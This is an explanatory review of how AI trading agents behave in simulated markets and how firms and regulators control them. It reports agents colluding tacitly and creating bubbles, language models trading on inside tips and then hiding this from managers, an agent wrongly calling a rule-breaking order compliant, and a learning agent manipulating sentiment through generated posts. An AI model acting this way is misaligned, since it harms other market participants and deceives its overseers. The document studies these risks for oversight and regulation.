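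In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues avoid the problem by defining collusion as behaviour in which agents earn more than the competitive profit and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Other traders lose the same amount whether the agents over-prune or use price-triggered punishment, but Brown's objection is more persuasive for over-pruning, where the agents trade too little because of bad estimates and don't respond to each other at all. For price-triggered punishment, "coordination" seems a fair description whatever the law calls it.

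### Agents that create a bubble together

In a second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their Q-learning agents a planning module that predicts how a trade now will change the market later. The simulated market also included trend followers, and arbitrageurs with limited means to bet against them.

When good news arrived, the agents bought more than it warranted. Trend followers joined in, and the price rose past the fundamental value justified by the news. The agents then sold together at the inflated price. In his slides, Goldstein (2026) calls the result a "crash-like reversal". The agents can also drive a price too low and then buy back.

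A bubble is harder to coordinate than a cartel. Suppose an asset is worth 110 and has reached 120, and two agents hold five lots each. Every lot they sell lowers the price by 1. If they take turns selling, each gets an average of about 115 per lot. But an agent that sells all its lots first averages 117.5 and leaves the other with 112.5, so each has a reason to stop taking turns once the bubble is large. Threatening to exclude an agent from the bubble is also a weak punishment at the start, because a large bubble may not form if that agent refuses to buy.

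The planning agents overcame both problems without communicating, by using combinations of price triggers. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market more fragile. More aggressive trading by informed agents was part of the harm in this market, although a regulator worried only about the cartel might want more of it.

### When everyone prefers a higher price

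*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes how overpricing can arise without punishment or trend followers. The model has two learning agents, one representing all market makers and the other everyone who trades with them. The market maker chooses how strongly trades move the price, and the other agent chooses how much to trade. Both hold cash and some of the asset, which they value at the current price.

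Suppose the trader buys with probability $\varphi$, a purchase raises the price by a proportion $a$, and a sale lowers it by a proportion $b$. The expected change in the price $P$ per round is then $\kappa P$, where

$$\kappa = \varphi a - (1-\varphi)b$$

An agent that holds $I$ units at price $P$ expects to gain $\kappa P I$. If purchases raise the price by 4%, sales lower it by 2%, and the two are equally likely, the average price change $\kappa$ is 1%. At a price of 100, an agent with 60 units then expects to gain 60, and one with 40 units expects to gain 40. Trading only moves cash and units between them, but both become richer on paper when purchases move the price more than sales do.

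Foscari and colleagues compare the market price with a fundamental price that receives the same random shocks but doesn't respond to trades. The gap between the two grows without limit if

$$\varphi\log(1+a) + (1-\varphi)\log(1-b) > 0$$

With the numbers above, the left side is about 0.0095 per round, so after 100 rounds the price would typically be around 2.6 times the fundamental. Foscari and colleagues prove that agents that gradually adjust their strategies to increase their wealth reach the overpricing region in finite time. The incentive remains when agents care about long-run wealth.

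This result depends on strong assumptions. Nothing in the price equation pulls an overpriced asset back to its fundamental value. The model also excludes short positions, which profit when a price falls, on the grounds that they cancel out across the whole market. But a short seller would have an incentive to push the price down, and neither agent in the model does. The gains also exist only at the quoted price, because the two agents are the whole market and have nobody else to sell to. The model is therefore most useful as a warning about rewards that value holdings at the latest price, which a single agent can also exploit.

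### Shared models and correlated trades

Agents can destabilise a market without gaining anything from it. A shared model or similar data, like the similar stop-loss rules that worried Hall, could make many firms' agents sell together, even if no agent has information about the others. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, warns that generative-AI systems at most investment firms could give a "sell" signal at the same time and trigger a crash.

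The effect of correlation is easy to calculate. If $n$ agents each send orders with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the standard deviation of their combined order is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

For 50 agents, this gives:

| Correlation between agents | Combined order, in multiples of one agent's order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 17 |
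| 0.5 | 36 |
| 1 | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the combined order. A limit on each agent doesn't prevent this. If 50 agents may each sell up to 1% of a day's trading volume in an hour, together they can sell half a day's volume in that hour without any of them breaking the limit.

Falling prices can trigger more selling. If each £1 of sales leads other agents to sell another 40p, and those sales have the same effect, total sales come to £1.67. At 80p, the total is £5. Doubling the response triples the total, so a few more firms adopting similar agents can make a market much more fragile.

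Similar training can also lead agents to make the same mistake. *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), simulates investors who must decide whether to withdraw from a mutual fund early. It builds on models of bank runs, in which each investor's best choice depends on what the others do, and measures fragility by how many investors withdraw early when economic conditions don't justify it. Q-learning investors coordinated well but tended to withdraw too early. Language-model investors were closer to the theoretical predictions, but they formed different beliefs, which weakened their coordination.

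These different beliefs are some evidence against the idea that language-model traders will all reach the same conclusion. But a withdrawal game is very different from 50 firms reading the same news through one company's model. An update from that company could also change every firm's agent on the same day. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) notes that the systemic risk from similar trading strategies is still debated.

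These problems can arise even when every agent passes its own checks. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proves the general point with an example from lending. Each component of a bank's system passes its own check because it gives the same decision to applicants with the same score. But people with short credit histories get lower scores because their creditworthiness is more uncertain. The bank as a whole therefore approves them less often than equally creditworthy applicants with longer histories.

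One proposal is to monitor the whole group of agents and compare its behaviour with what a bank expects. In one simulation, designed to illustrate the idea, this gave an earlier warning than waiting for a prohibited outcome would have. The bank could monitor its own agents this way, but the monitor would not cover other firms' agents.

### From simulated agents to real ones

Goldstein thinks these experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, whereas AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". This argument is reasonable for a Q-learning agent that observes only two values and a price, but less convincing for more capable agents, which might recognise a test.

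Even an agent that can't tell it is in a laboratory may behave differently in a real market because it learns from different data. Dou and colleagues' agents knew exactly what each asset would be worth, traded one asset at a time, and usually faced one rival. They used a table with 46,500 entries, far fewer than an agent would need for a real order book. Coordination also weakened as the number of agents rose towards nine, although in the low-noise market the decline began only at four agents.

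The agents also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. With one period per second and a 6.5-hour trading day, that is between three and 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their agents in simulators, where this much practice is feasible. But in the main experiments, the two agents learned together from the beginning. Rival firms would normally train their agents separately, each with its own guess about how the others behave. It is an open question whether agents trained this way would coordinate when they met, or could learn to do so before the market changed.

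Other researchers have questioned whether Q-learning agents collude at all. Xavier Lambin's *Less than Meets the Eye* (2024) attributes some "seeming collusion" to simultaneous experiments. In the worked example, if both agents happen to cut their orders from four lots to three at the same time, each agent's profit rises from 16 to 18. If only one agent cut its order, its profit would fall to 15. Agents that often experiment at the same time may therefore overestimate the value of small orders.

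Dou and colleagues respond that the studies that find high profits without punishment mostly restrict what their algorithms can do. They also accept that over-pruning might not count as collusion under the stricter definition used in earlier research on retail prices. Lambin's criticism is less convincing for the low-noise result. If simultaneous experiments had caused the high profits, those profits should have continued when the agents could no longer see the last price, but the score fell to zero.

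Researchers can't yet settle the question with real trading data because, as Goldstein points out, they don't know which market participants use which algorithms. In July 2025, Dou and colleagues listed the cartel experiment as under revision for the *American Economic Review*, so its peer review was unfinished. The experiments so far show that coordination without communication is possible in simple markets with a few informed agents, but not how common it would be elsewhere.

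### What one agent's reward would have to measure

Byrd's shaped reward used a detector that looked at one agent's own orders. Such a detector won't reveal tacit coordination, because an order for three lots isn't suspicious by itself. Coordination affects the gap between the price and the true value, which is 4 when the agents compete and 6 when they act as a cartel. A bubble also widens this gap, so penalizing the gap could discourage both coordination and bubbles.

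Suppose a designer subtracts 2 from each agent's reward for every unit of the gap:

| Lots bought by each agent | Gap | Profit each | Reward each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Now even agents that coordinated perfectly would buy four lots each, the same as competing agents without the penalty.

To calculate this penalty, a designer has to know the true value. That is possible for an option, whose payout is known when it expires, but a company's shares have no such date. An agent would also be penalised for its rival's behaviour. If A buys four lots and B buys three, both are penalised for a gap of 5, although only B bought less than the competitive amount. The designer could instead calculate, for each agent, how much smaller the gap would have been if that agent had bought the competitive amount. This would penalise B for one unit and A for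 none. But the competitive amount depends on how many other traders have the same information, and the calculation assumes that the other traders would not have changed their orders in response.

A firm also has little reason to adopt the penalty alone. Suppose the two agents have each been earning a profit of 18, and one firm introduces the penalty. If the rival responds by buying four lots, the penalised agent's best order is five lots, which earns a profit of only 15.

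To set a penalty for correlated selling, a firm needs information that it can't get by testing its agent alone. Suppose the harm to the market grows with the square of total sales. An agent that sells one unit in a simulator with no other sellers does 1 unit of harm. If 49 other agents are also selling one unit each, its sale raises the total harm from 2,401 to 2,500, an increase of 99. A penalty based on testing the agent alone would therefore be about a hundred times too small. To set the right one, the firm would have to know how much the other 49 agents were going to sell, which their owners have good reason to keep secret.

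## Whether language-model agents follow market rules

A firm that trades with a language model usually can't change the reward, because the model's developer has already trained it. The firm controls only the mandate it writes and the tools it connects. Good conduct is easier to ask for, though, because a language model can read and explain a rule such as "do not trade on inside information". The designer of a Q-learning agent would have to build that rule into the reward or the list of actions. A language model that can explain a rule may still break it, so the firm has to measure what the agent does.

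Byrd's Q-learning agent learned to spoof by trying it and repeating what made money. A language model doesn't learn from its profits in this way unless someone trains it further, although it can read about its past results. Its breaches are more likely to come from handling orders carelessly or pursuing the goal in its mandate too far.

### Two language models as market makers

Nandi and colleagues looked for such breaches in 1,680 simulated sessions of TradeGauntlet, published in November 2026. The traders were two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Every minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders and fills, and the reason for any rejected order, then replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to make a market while holding no more than 30 lots in either direction.

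In half the sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Some sessions also had a gate. The strictest gate rejected any order that was larger than twice the reference depth, would put the agent's orders at a third price on one side, or would trade with one of the agent's own orders. It also capped the agent's total orders on each side at twice the reference depth.

Neither model set off an alert in the buying task. Sonnet bought nearly all of its 40 lots and Haiku about 60%. In market making, every alert was a self-match. The last column gives the average number of lots that the model both bought and sold.

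| Model | Reminder | Gate | Sessions | Sessions with a self-match | Two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | None | 30 | 10 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | No | Strictest | 30 | 0 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | Yes | None | 30 | 2 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | Yes | Strictest | 30 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Haiku | No | None | 120 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | No | Strictest | 120 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Haiku | Yes | None | 120 | 1 | 10.9 |
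| Haiku | Yes | Strictest | 120 | 0 | 10.5 |

Sonnet probably traded with itself more often than Haiku did because it traded more and quoted at several prices at once. Without a gate, the reminder cut Sonnet's sessions with a self-match from ten to two, with no detectable change in its fills. Haiku had hardly any self-matches to prevent, and the reminder reduced its fills by about a fifth. The reminder also seems to have disrupted the format of Haiku's replies. In market making, 45 of Haiku's 360 sessions with the reminder contained a reply that the simulator couldn't read, compared with 4 of 360 without it.

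The gate eliminated self-matches but reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. Most of that reduction was probably unrelated to self-matches, since 63 of the 89 orders that the gate rejected broke the limit on price levels and only 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders. A broker could keep the self-match check and drop the limit on price levels, but the gate would then do less to prevent layering.

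Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design manipulative strategies. They described the market and the exact alert rules, and asked for order schedules that would profit from the price response without setting off an alert. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. This is encouraging, but the test covered one model and one wording, and the request made its manipulative purpose obvious, which an ordinary trading task would not do.

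### What zero alerts can hide

The gate rejected every order that would have caused a self-match, so the detector found none. The zeros in the table therefore do not show that Sonnet had learned to avoid self-matches. The 16 rejected orders show that it was still submitting orders that would have caused them.

The same thing happens with large displayed orders. Other traders in TradeGauntlet offer 10 lots at each price, so the strictest gate limits the agent to 20 lots per side. The alert for a group of suspect orders requires at least 30 lots, so no agent can trigger it while the gate is on, whatever its intent.

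A clean record is stronger evidence of compliance when there is no gate, but only for conduct that the detector covers. Nandi and colleagues found that manipulative strategies could escape their conduct rules altogether. A session can also be too short for misconduct to develop. Haiku and Sonnet each had about a dozen decisions in which to learn that prices sometimes reacted to their orders, whereas Byrd's agent trained for ten simulated days.

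### Rules in the prompt, breaches in the orders

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted the orders that models attempted, including those a gate then stopped. Each model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. Every prompt contained the trading rules, which came from simplified versions of the American, Chinese and Hong Kong markets and two invented ones. For example, the Chinese version banned trades at prices more than 10% above or below the previous day's close, and barred traders from selling shares on the day they bought them.

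Luo and colleagues scored sessions with no orders as having no breaches, which favours cautious models. The last column therefore gives an estimated breach rate for sessions with at least one order, calculated by dividing the published rate by the share of sessions that had an order.

| Model | Orders that broke a market rule | Sessions with no orders | Breach rate in the other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
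| GPT-6 Astra | 8.0% | 42.5% | about 14% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | about 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 17.2% | about 14% |

GPT-6 Astra's apparent advantage disappears. When these models traded, about one order in seven or eight broke a rule in the prompt. Some of the checks needed information that the prompt left out, such as how many shares the model had bought that day. Adding this information did not clearly help. The share of orders rejected for any reason fell from 8.9% to 7.8% for Astra but rose from 11.5% to 12.3% for Fable.

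An earlier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, broke a rule that was visible to it. The share price had risen from $102.30 to $118.10. The model wrote that this was a 15.4% rise, far beyond the 10% limit, then ordered the sale of 900 shares at that price and said the order was compliant.

Rejections also varied with the wording of the prompt. Astra had 14.6% of its orders rejected when the prompt gave it an aggressive personality, compared with 3.2% when the personality was conservative. All three models had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit. These comparisons used different price paths, so they are only suggestive.

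Luo and colleagues also tested whether language models could recognise market abuse in other traders' records. They marked 900 trades or orders, half of which belonged to a manipulative pattern such as spoofing or wash trading. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of manipulative records that a model identifies with the share of its alerts that are correct. The four language models scored between 61% and 71%. A simple statistical model scored 89%, but it had trained on 900 labelled examples and the language models had none.

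Some of the language models' apparent skill came from the names of the accounts. When Luo and colleagues replaced names that revealed an account's role with neutral ones, the models' scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. A firm that uses one language model to supervise another should also be careful about what it shows the supervisor. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of 128 invalid orders when it saw only the order, the rules and the account. It approved 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation, and 2 when it was instructed to check the order explicitly. The other models showed no clear effect of this kind.

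### Keeping to a risk mandate

A mandate's limits are usually numbers, which should make them easier to follow than a ban on deception, but an agent has to apply them while prices and its own holdings keep changing. Huang and colleagues built the RISCTrade benchmark (2026) to test compliance with such limits across several markets.

*LiveMACE* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. An agent running on the model Qwen3-Max was allowed to hold at most 15% of its portfolio in any one asset. It spent exactly $1,500 of its $10,000 on the cryptocurrency ether. The price then rose about 5%, which took the holding to 15.69%. The agent sold just enough to return to 15%, then placed two orders for another coin in the same round, each for 15% of the portfolio.

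The agent had treated the limit as a target. To stay below 15% after a 10% price rise, it could have put at most about 13.8% into ether at the start. It also failed to add the second order to the first. A few lines of ordinary code could do both calculations. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets whose limits are kept outside the prompt because written risk guidance proved unreliable in earlier work.

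*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports better results: 97.5% of losses stayed within the agents' declared budgets, and the agents exceeded their limit of five positions in only one of 24 runs. But the title suggests that a control layer was partly responsible, so these figures don't show how well the agents would have followed instructions without it.

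Written limits can change how much an agent invests. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), four risk rules in the prompt reduced the share of the portfolio in stocks by 28 percentage points. The largest fall from a peak shrank by 8 points, but returns also dropped by 7.5 points. A single rule, to hold 30% cash when markets looked risky, reduced the largest fall slightly more than the four rules did and lowered returns by 5.6 points. No rule improved the choice of stocks. The agents lowered their risk mainly by investing less, as instructed.

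### The insider-trading experiment

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested whether a model would break a rule when doing so helped it reach its goal. They gave GPT-4 the role of an investment manager at a firm under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, along with a warning that management would disapprove of insider trading. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), it traded on the tip more often than not. When questioned about inside information, it kept up a false explanation over 80% of the time.

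Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that this result proves less than it seems to. The experimenters supplied the role and the goal, and changes to the instructions greatly altered how often GPT-4 traded. A misleading answer also doesn't have to serve a purpose. If a program tossed one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it, about a quarter of its records would look like a deliberate cover-up. A better test would check whether a model makes false statements more often when they protect its gains than when they don't.

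These are good reasons not to conclude that GPT-4 had developed a dishonest goal of its own. They are less reassuring for a trading firm, which also gives its agent a role and a profit goal. If its agent behaved the same way, the firm would have an illegal trade and a false report about it, whatever the cause.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. It used four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure, with 100 runs of each combination. It also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one traded and reported to the manager.

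| Outcome | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, if it had traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when questioned, if it had hidden it before | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams were much more likely than single agents to trade, but once they had traded, they were hardly more likely to lie. They may have traded more partly because of how Onyame and colleagues divided the work. The first agent's job included passing on private market signals, so the agent that traded received the tip as part of another agent's briefing.

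Ethical instructions worked much better on single agents than on teams. Under the strongest pressure, which Onyame and colleagues call "existential", teams with ethical instructions still traded on the tip and kept up the deception in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents. Firms that split a trading task among several agents therefore can't assume that an instruction tested on one agent will work for the group.

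Further training was more effective. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. The share of teams that traded on the tip fell from 68% to 37%, and the share that also kept up the deception fell from 62% to 30%.

A second stage of training reduced the latter figure to 15%. In this stage, a small model with honesty training acts as the teacher. The student, which is often larger, writes its own answers, and at each point $s$ in an answer, training compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next word $v$:

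$$\sum_v \pi_{\text{student}}(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid s)}$$

If the student gives 80% probability to a word that begins a denial and 20% to one that begins a confession, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%, the sum is about 1.36. It would be zero if the models agreed, and training adjusts the student to reduce it.

After the training, the models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most about 3 percentage points. Onyame and colleagues did not test whether it made them worse traders. The rates in the table may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, which are much stronger than the seven tested.

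### When another program chooses the message

A language model can take part in manipulation without any sign of it in its instructions. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, paired a small Llama model, which wrote social media posts, with a trading agent that learned from profit. At each step, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1 for how positive the next post should be. The software turned that number into words such as "extremely negative" and put them in the model's prompt.

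Another simulated trader read the posts and bought or sold according to their tone. The learning agent had no information about what its second number meant, and its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Byrd reports that the agent learned to use the posts to influence the other trader. Its average profit was 50% higher than when it couldn't post, and the other trader's losses were 14% larger.

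The dollar amounts make the result less clear. Averaged over the nine securities tested, the agent's daily profit rose from about $533 to $803, while the other trader's loss rose only from about $17 to $20. Most of the extra profit must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the historical orders the simulator replayed, which couldn't react to the agent. Profits also varied by thousands of dollars between trials. If the 180 trials in each experiment were independent, the increase would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Comparing the same days with and without posts might settle this.

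Even so, the arrangement shows a weakness in relying on a model's refusals. Sonnet refused when Nandi and colleagues described a spoofing scheme to it, but the Llama model received a list of recent orders and a request for an upbeat or gloomy post. Nothing suggested that the agent behind the request would profit from the reaction to the post.

### What training on a rule book could fix

Hall proposes training agents on market rule books, which goes further than putting the rules in a prompt. The honesty training offers some support for this proposal, since it changed how models behaved in a situation that the training examples did not cover. It also reduced persistent deception whether the scenario made detection seem likely or unlikely. Hall wanted roughly this comparison, to distinguish an agent that values compliance from one that only avoids getting caught. But the scenario has been public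 since 2023, and newer models may recognise it as a test.

Many of the breaches in these studies came from failing to apply a rule to the order about to be sent, rather than from dishonesty or ignorance of the rule. The models in ReguSim were given the rules, and Qwen3-Max knew its limit was 15%. More training on the text of the rules probably wouldn't help much with this, but a calculation before each order would. Training seems more promising for insider trading and spoofing, where the agent's reasons matter and a check on a single order can't reveal them. In a system like Byrd's, the training would also have to cover the program that chooses the message, because even a well-trained model that writes the message can't correct a purpose it has no information about.

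None of these studies compares the same agent with and without a conduct instruction while it trades real money against people who can react. The effect could fade over months of trading or under losses larger than any in a simulator. The same one-sentence instruction made Sonnet more careful with little downside but made Haiku trade less for no visible benefit, so the effect could also change with the next version of a model, and a firm would have to measure it again after each update.

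## Limits and stop controls outside the agent

An agent may not apply a rule even when the rule is in its prompt or training, so a firm can put a program between the agent and the exchange to check every order and reject any that breaks a limit. The program works the same way whether the agent follows fixed rules, learned its policy or runs on a language model. But it can only check what it has data on, which is mostly the price, size and number of orders.

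### One order on its way to the exchange

Suppose a fund's agent sends an order to buy 3,000 shares at up to £100.05 when the midpoint is £100.01. The fund isn't a member of the exchange, so the order goes through a broker. The limits in this example are invented, but the types of control are standard.

A price collar rejects orders too far from the current price. With a 2% collar, the agent can bid up to about £102.01, so its order passes. An order mistyped as £1,000.50, with the decimal point in the wrong place, would be rejected. The agent's order also passes a size limit of 5,000 shares and a value limit of £500,000.

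The fund has a position limit of 10,000 shares. It holds 5,000 and has unfilled orders to buy another 3,000. The new order is for 3,000 more. If the gate counts only the shares the fund holds, the new order brings the total to 8,000 and passes. But if every order fills, the fund will have 11,000, so a gate that includes unfilled orders rejects the new one.

The agent tries again with 2,000 shares, which brings the total to exactly 10,000. The broker now checks the order against the fund's credit limit, which caps what the fund could owe the broker across all its trading. A message throttle counts the agent's recent orders and cancellations and blocks any above a maximum rate. Self-match prevention checks whether the order would trade with the fund's own offers.

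The exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading if the price moves too far too quickly. The fund and the broker can each use a kill switch, which cancels the agent's open orders and blocks new ones. Surveillance software later searches the day's records for suspicious patterns.

| Control | Information it uses | Duty it mainly protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The order's price and the market price | Do not amplify shocks | Many small moves in one direction |
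| Size and position limits | The order, holdings and open orders | Stay within the mandate | Holdings at other brokers |
| Credit limit | The customer's total exposure at this broker | Stay within the mandate | Harm to anybody but the broker and customer |
| Message throttle | The number of recent messages | Do not amplify shocks | Manipulation that needs few messages |
| Self-match prevention | The customer's own open orders | Do not trade with yourself | Accounts elsewhere with the same owner |
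| Kill switch | A decision to stop, by a person or program | Be identifiable and stoppable | Positions the agent already holds |
| Circuit breaker | Price moves on that exchange | Do not amplify shocks | The cause of the move |
| Surveillance | Records of orders and trades | Send no deceptive orders; use no inside information | Harm done before the alert |

None of these controls is much use against tacit coordination. Agents that coordinate like those in Dou and colleagues' study trade less than competing agents would, so a cap on their orders has no effect.

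### What the law requires

The main American regulation is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains that the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange and those that let customers use their access. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker as a whole. Brokers must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders.

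A broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's agent can't raise its own limits. A narrow exception lets the broker hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but the first broker remains responsible. The first broker must also review the whole system every year, and its chief executive must certify it. The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", but it sets no numerical limits and doesn't mention a kill switch.

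The EU's equivalent is more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm:

- **Before deployment:** The firm tests the algorithm away from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management authorises it. The firm also sets limits on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on how many instruments and trading venues it can use.
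- **During trading:** Price collars and limits on order value, order volume and messages apply to every order. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system disables it until a member of staff turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk function both monitor trading, with alerts within five seconds.
- **In an emergency:** The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders, and can identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each one.
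- **Afterwards:** Automated surveillance looks for market manipulation and produces alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if part of the process is manual.

A broker that gives clients direct electronic access must apply its own controls to their orders, separate from any the clients use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have arrangements for managing volatility and suspending a member's access.

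In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published non-binding guidance on how to apply RTS 6. The guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), draws on a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. Most firms reviewed had pre-trade controls, but they set and governed them in different ways, and not always robustly.

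ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the running total as well as to each piece of an order, and to prevent traders from slicing a blocked order to get round the limit. This matters particularly for agents that can read why an order was rejected. If the size limit is 5,000 shares and the gate rejects an order for 6,000, an agent trying to complete its task may send two orders for 3,000.

The guidance also says that a firm can't escape the rules by having a trader authorise orders before they go out, because the trading is still algorithmic if software chose the price, quantity or timing. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it doesn't treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list of such uses is reviewed every year.

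### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight had many of these controls on the day its trading software failed. The failure came from a fault in ordinary fixed-rule software, not from learned behavior. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that tracked the shares it had bought or sold, and it stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

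In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, that server applied Power Peg to 212 parent orders. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others. It eventually lost over $460 million, slightly more than the figure Kumar gives. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%.

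The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably not have helped. Several other safeguards could have, but each had a gap:

| What Knight had | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Error checks on incoming orders | The fault was in the router, after those checks |
| A cap on prices more than 9.5% from the best quote | It didn't block smaller moves or cover orders received before the market opened |
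| A $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up | Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| 97 automated e-mails about the error before the opening | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |

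Senior staff noticed the positions at the opening, so slow human reactions were not the main reason for the delay. They looked for the cause while the router was still running, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those as well.

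Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so even a quick human response would have been expensive. An alert after five seconds would have come when the positions had reached about $12 million, and a person who took another minute to act would have stopped the router at around $160 million. An automatic block set at $2 million would have stopped it in under a second.

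The case is a strong argument for stopping first and diagnosing later, especially with a learning agent. Knight's engineers needed 45 minutes even though they could read the faulty program, and a neural network may have no faulty line of code to find.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved without checking whether others had similar weaknesses.

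### Harm within every limit

In *AI in Trading* (February 2026), the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body of banks, investors and other market participants, says that existing frameworks, including such controls, already manage "many" of the risks from AI well. Price collars, size limits and position limits operate outside the AI model, so they cap the exposure it can create even if nobody can explain its output. The FMSB therefore wants firms to concentrate on monitoring what models do, because it expects attempts to explain their internal workings to run into practical limits.

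This is convincing for losses like Knight's, because a working position limit would have capped the damage whatever had caused the orders. But the FMSB's evidence consists of discussions with its members, who have an interest in avoiding new rules, and it describes a market in which AI mostly supplies forecasts to conventional trading programs. When the FMSB says that trading systems are not fully autonomous, it means that people supervise them and can intervene, though they don't necessarily approve each order.

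The argument is weaker for harm to other traders, because such limits mainly measure the firm's own exposure. In Coscia's spoofing cycle, for example, the largest order was 122 lots, so a cap of 150 would have allowed every order. Each was priced within a few hundredths of the market. He sent 14 orders and cancellations in 609 milliseconds, which is not unusual for a fast market maker, and he never held more than 17 lots.

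A gate could also limit the orders that a trader displays, but in Nandi and colleagues' tests, this made an honest market maker lose some of its trades. Other kinds of misconduct are even harder for a gate to detect. A purchase based on inside information can be an ordinary order for 500 shares. An agent that manipulates a benchmark may need only modest trades and profit through a contract that the gate has no record of. And many agents can sell together while each stays within its limit.

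The FMSB accepts part of this in a hypothetical case about two firms that use reinforcement learning to make markets in corporate bonds. Both agents might withdraw their quotes at the same time. One agent might mistake the effect of its own trades for a signal and trade more. An agent might also discover that placing and cancelling large orders helps it trade. For the last problem, the FMSB recommends independent controls that detect prohibited patterns. It also admits that this much autonomy would make it difficult to say how a firm should test the system, or whether its controls are reasonably designed.

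It expresses less concern about collusion, which it describes as no different in principle from collusion between two human traders. That may be true of the harm, but a firm can forbid its human traders to talk to competitors and can read their messages, while agents can coordinate through prices alone.

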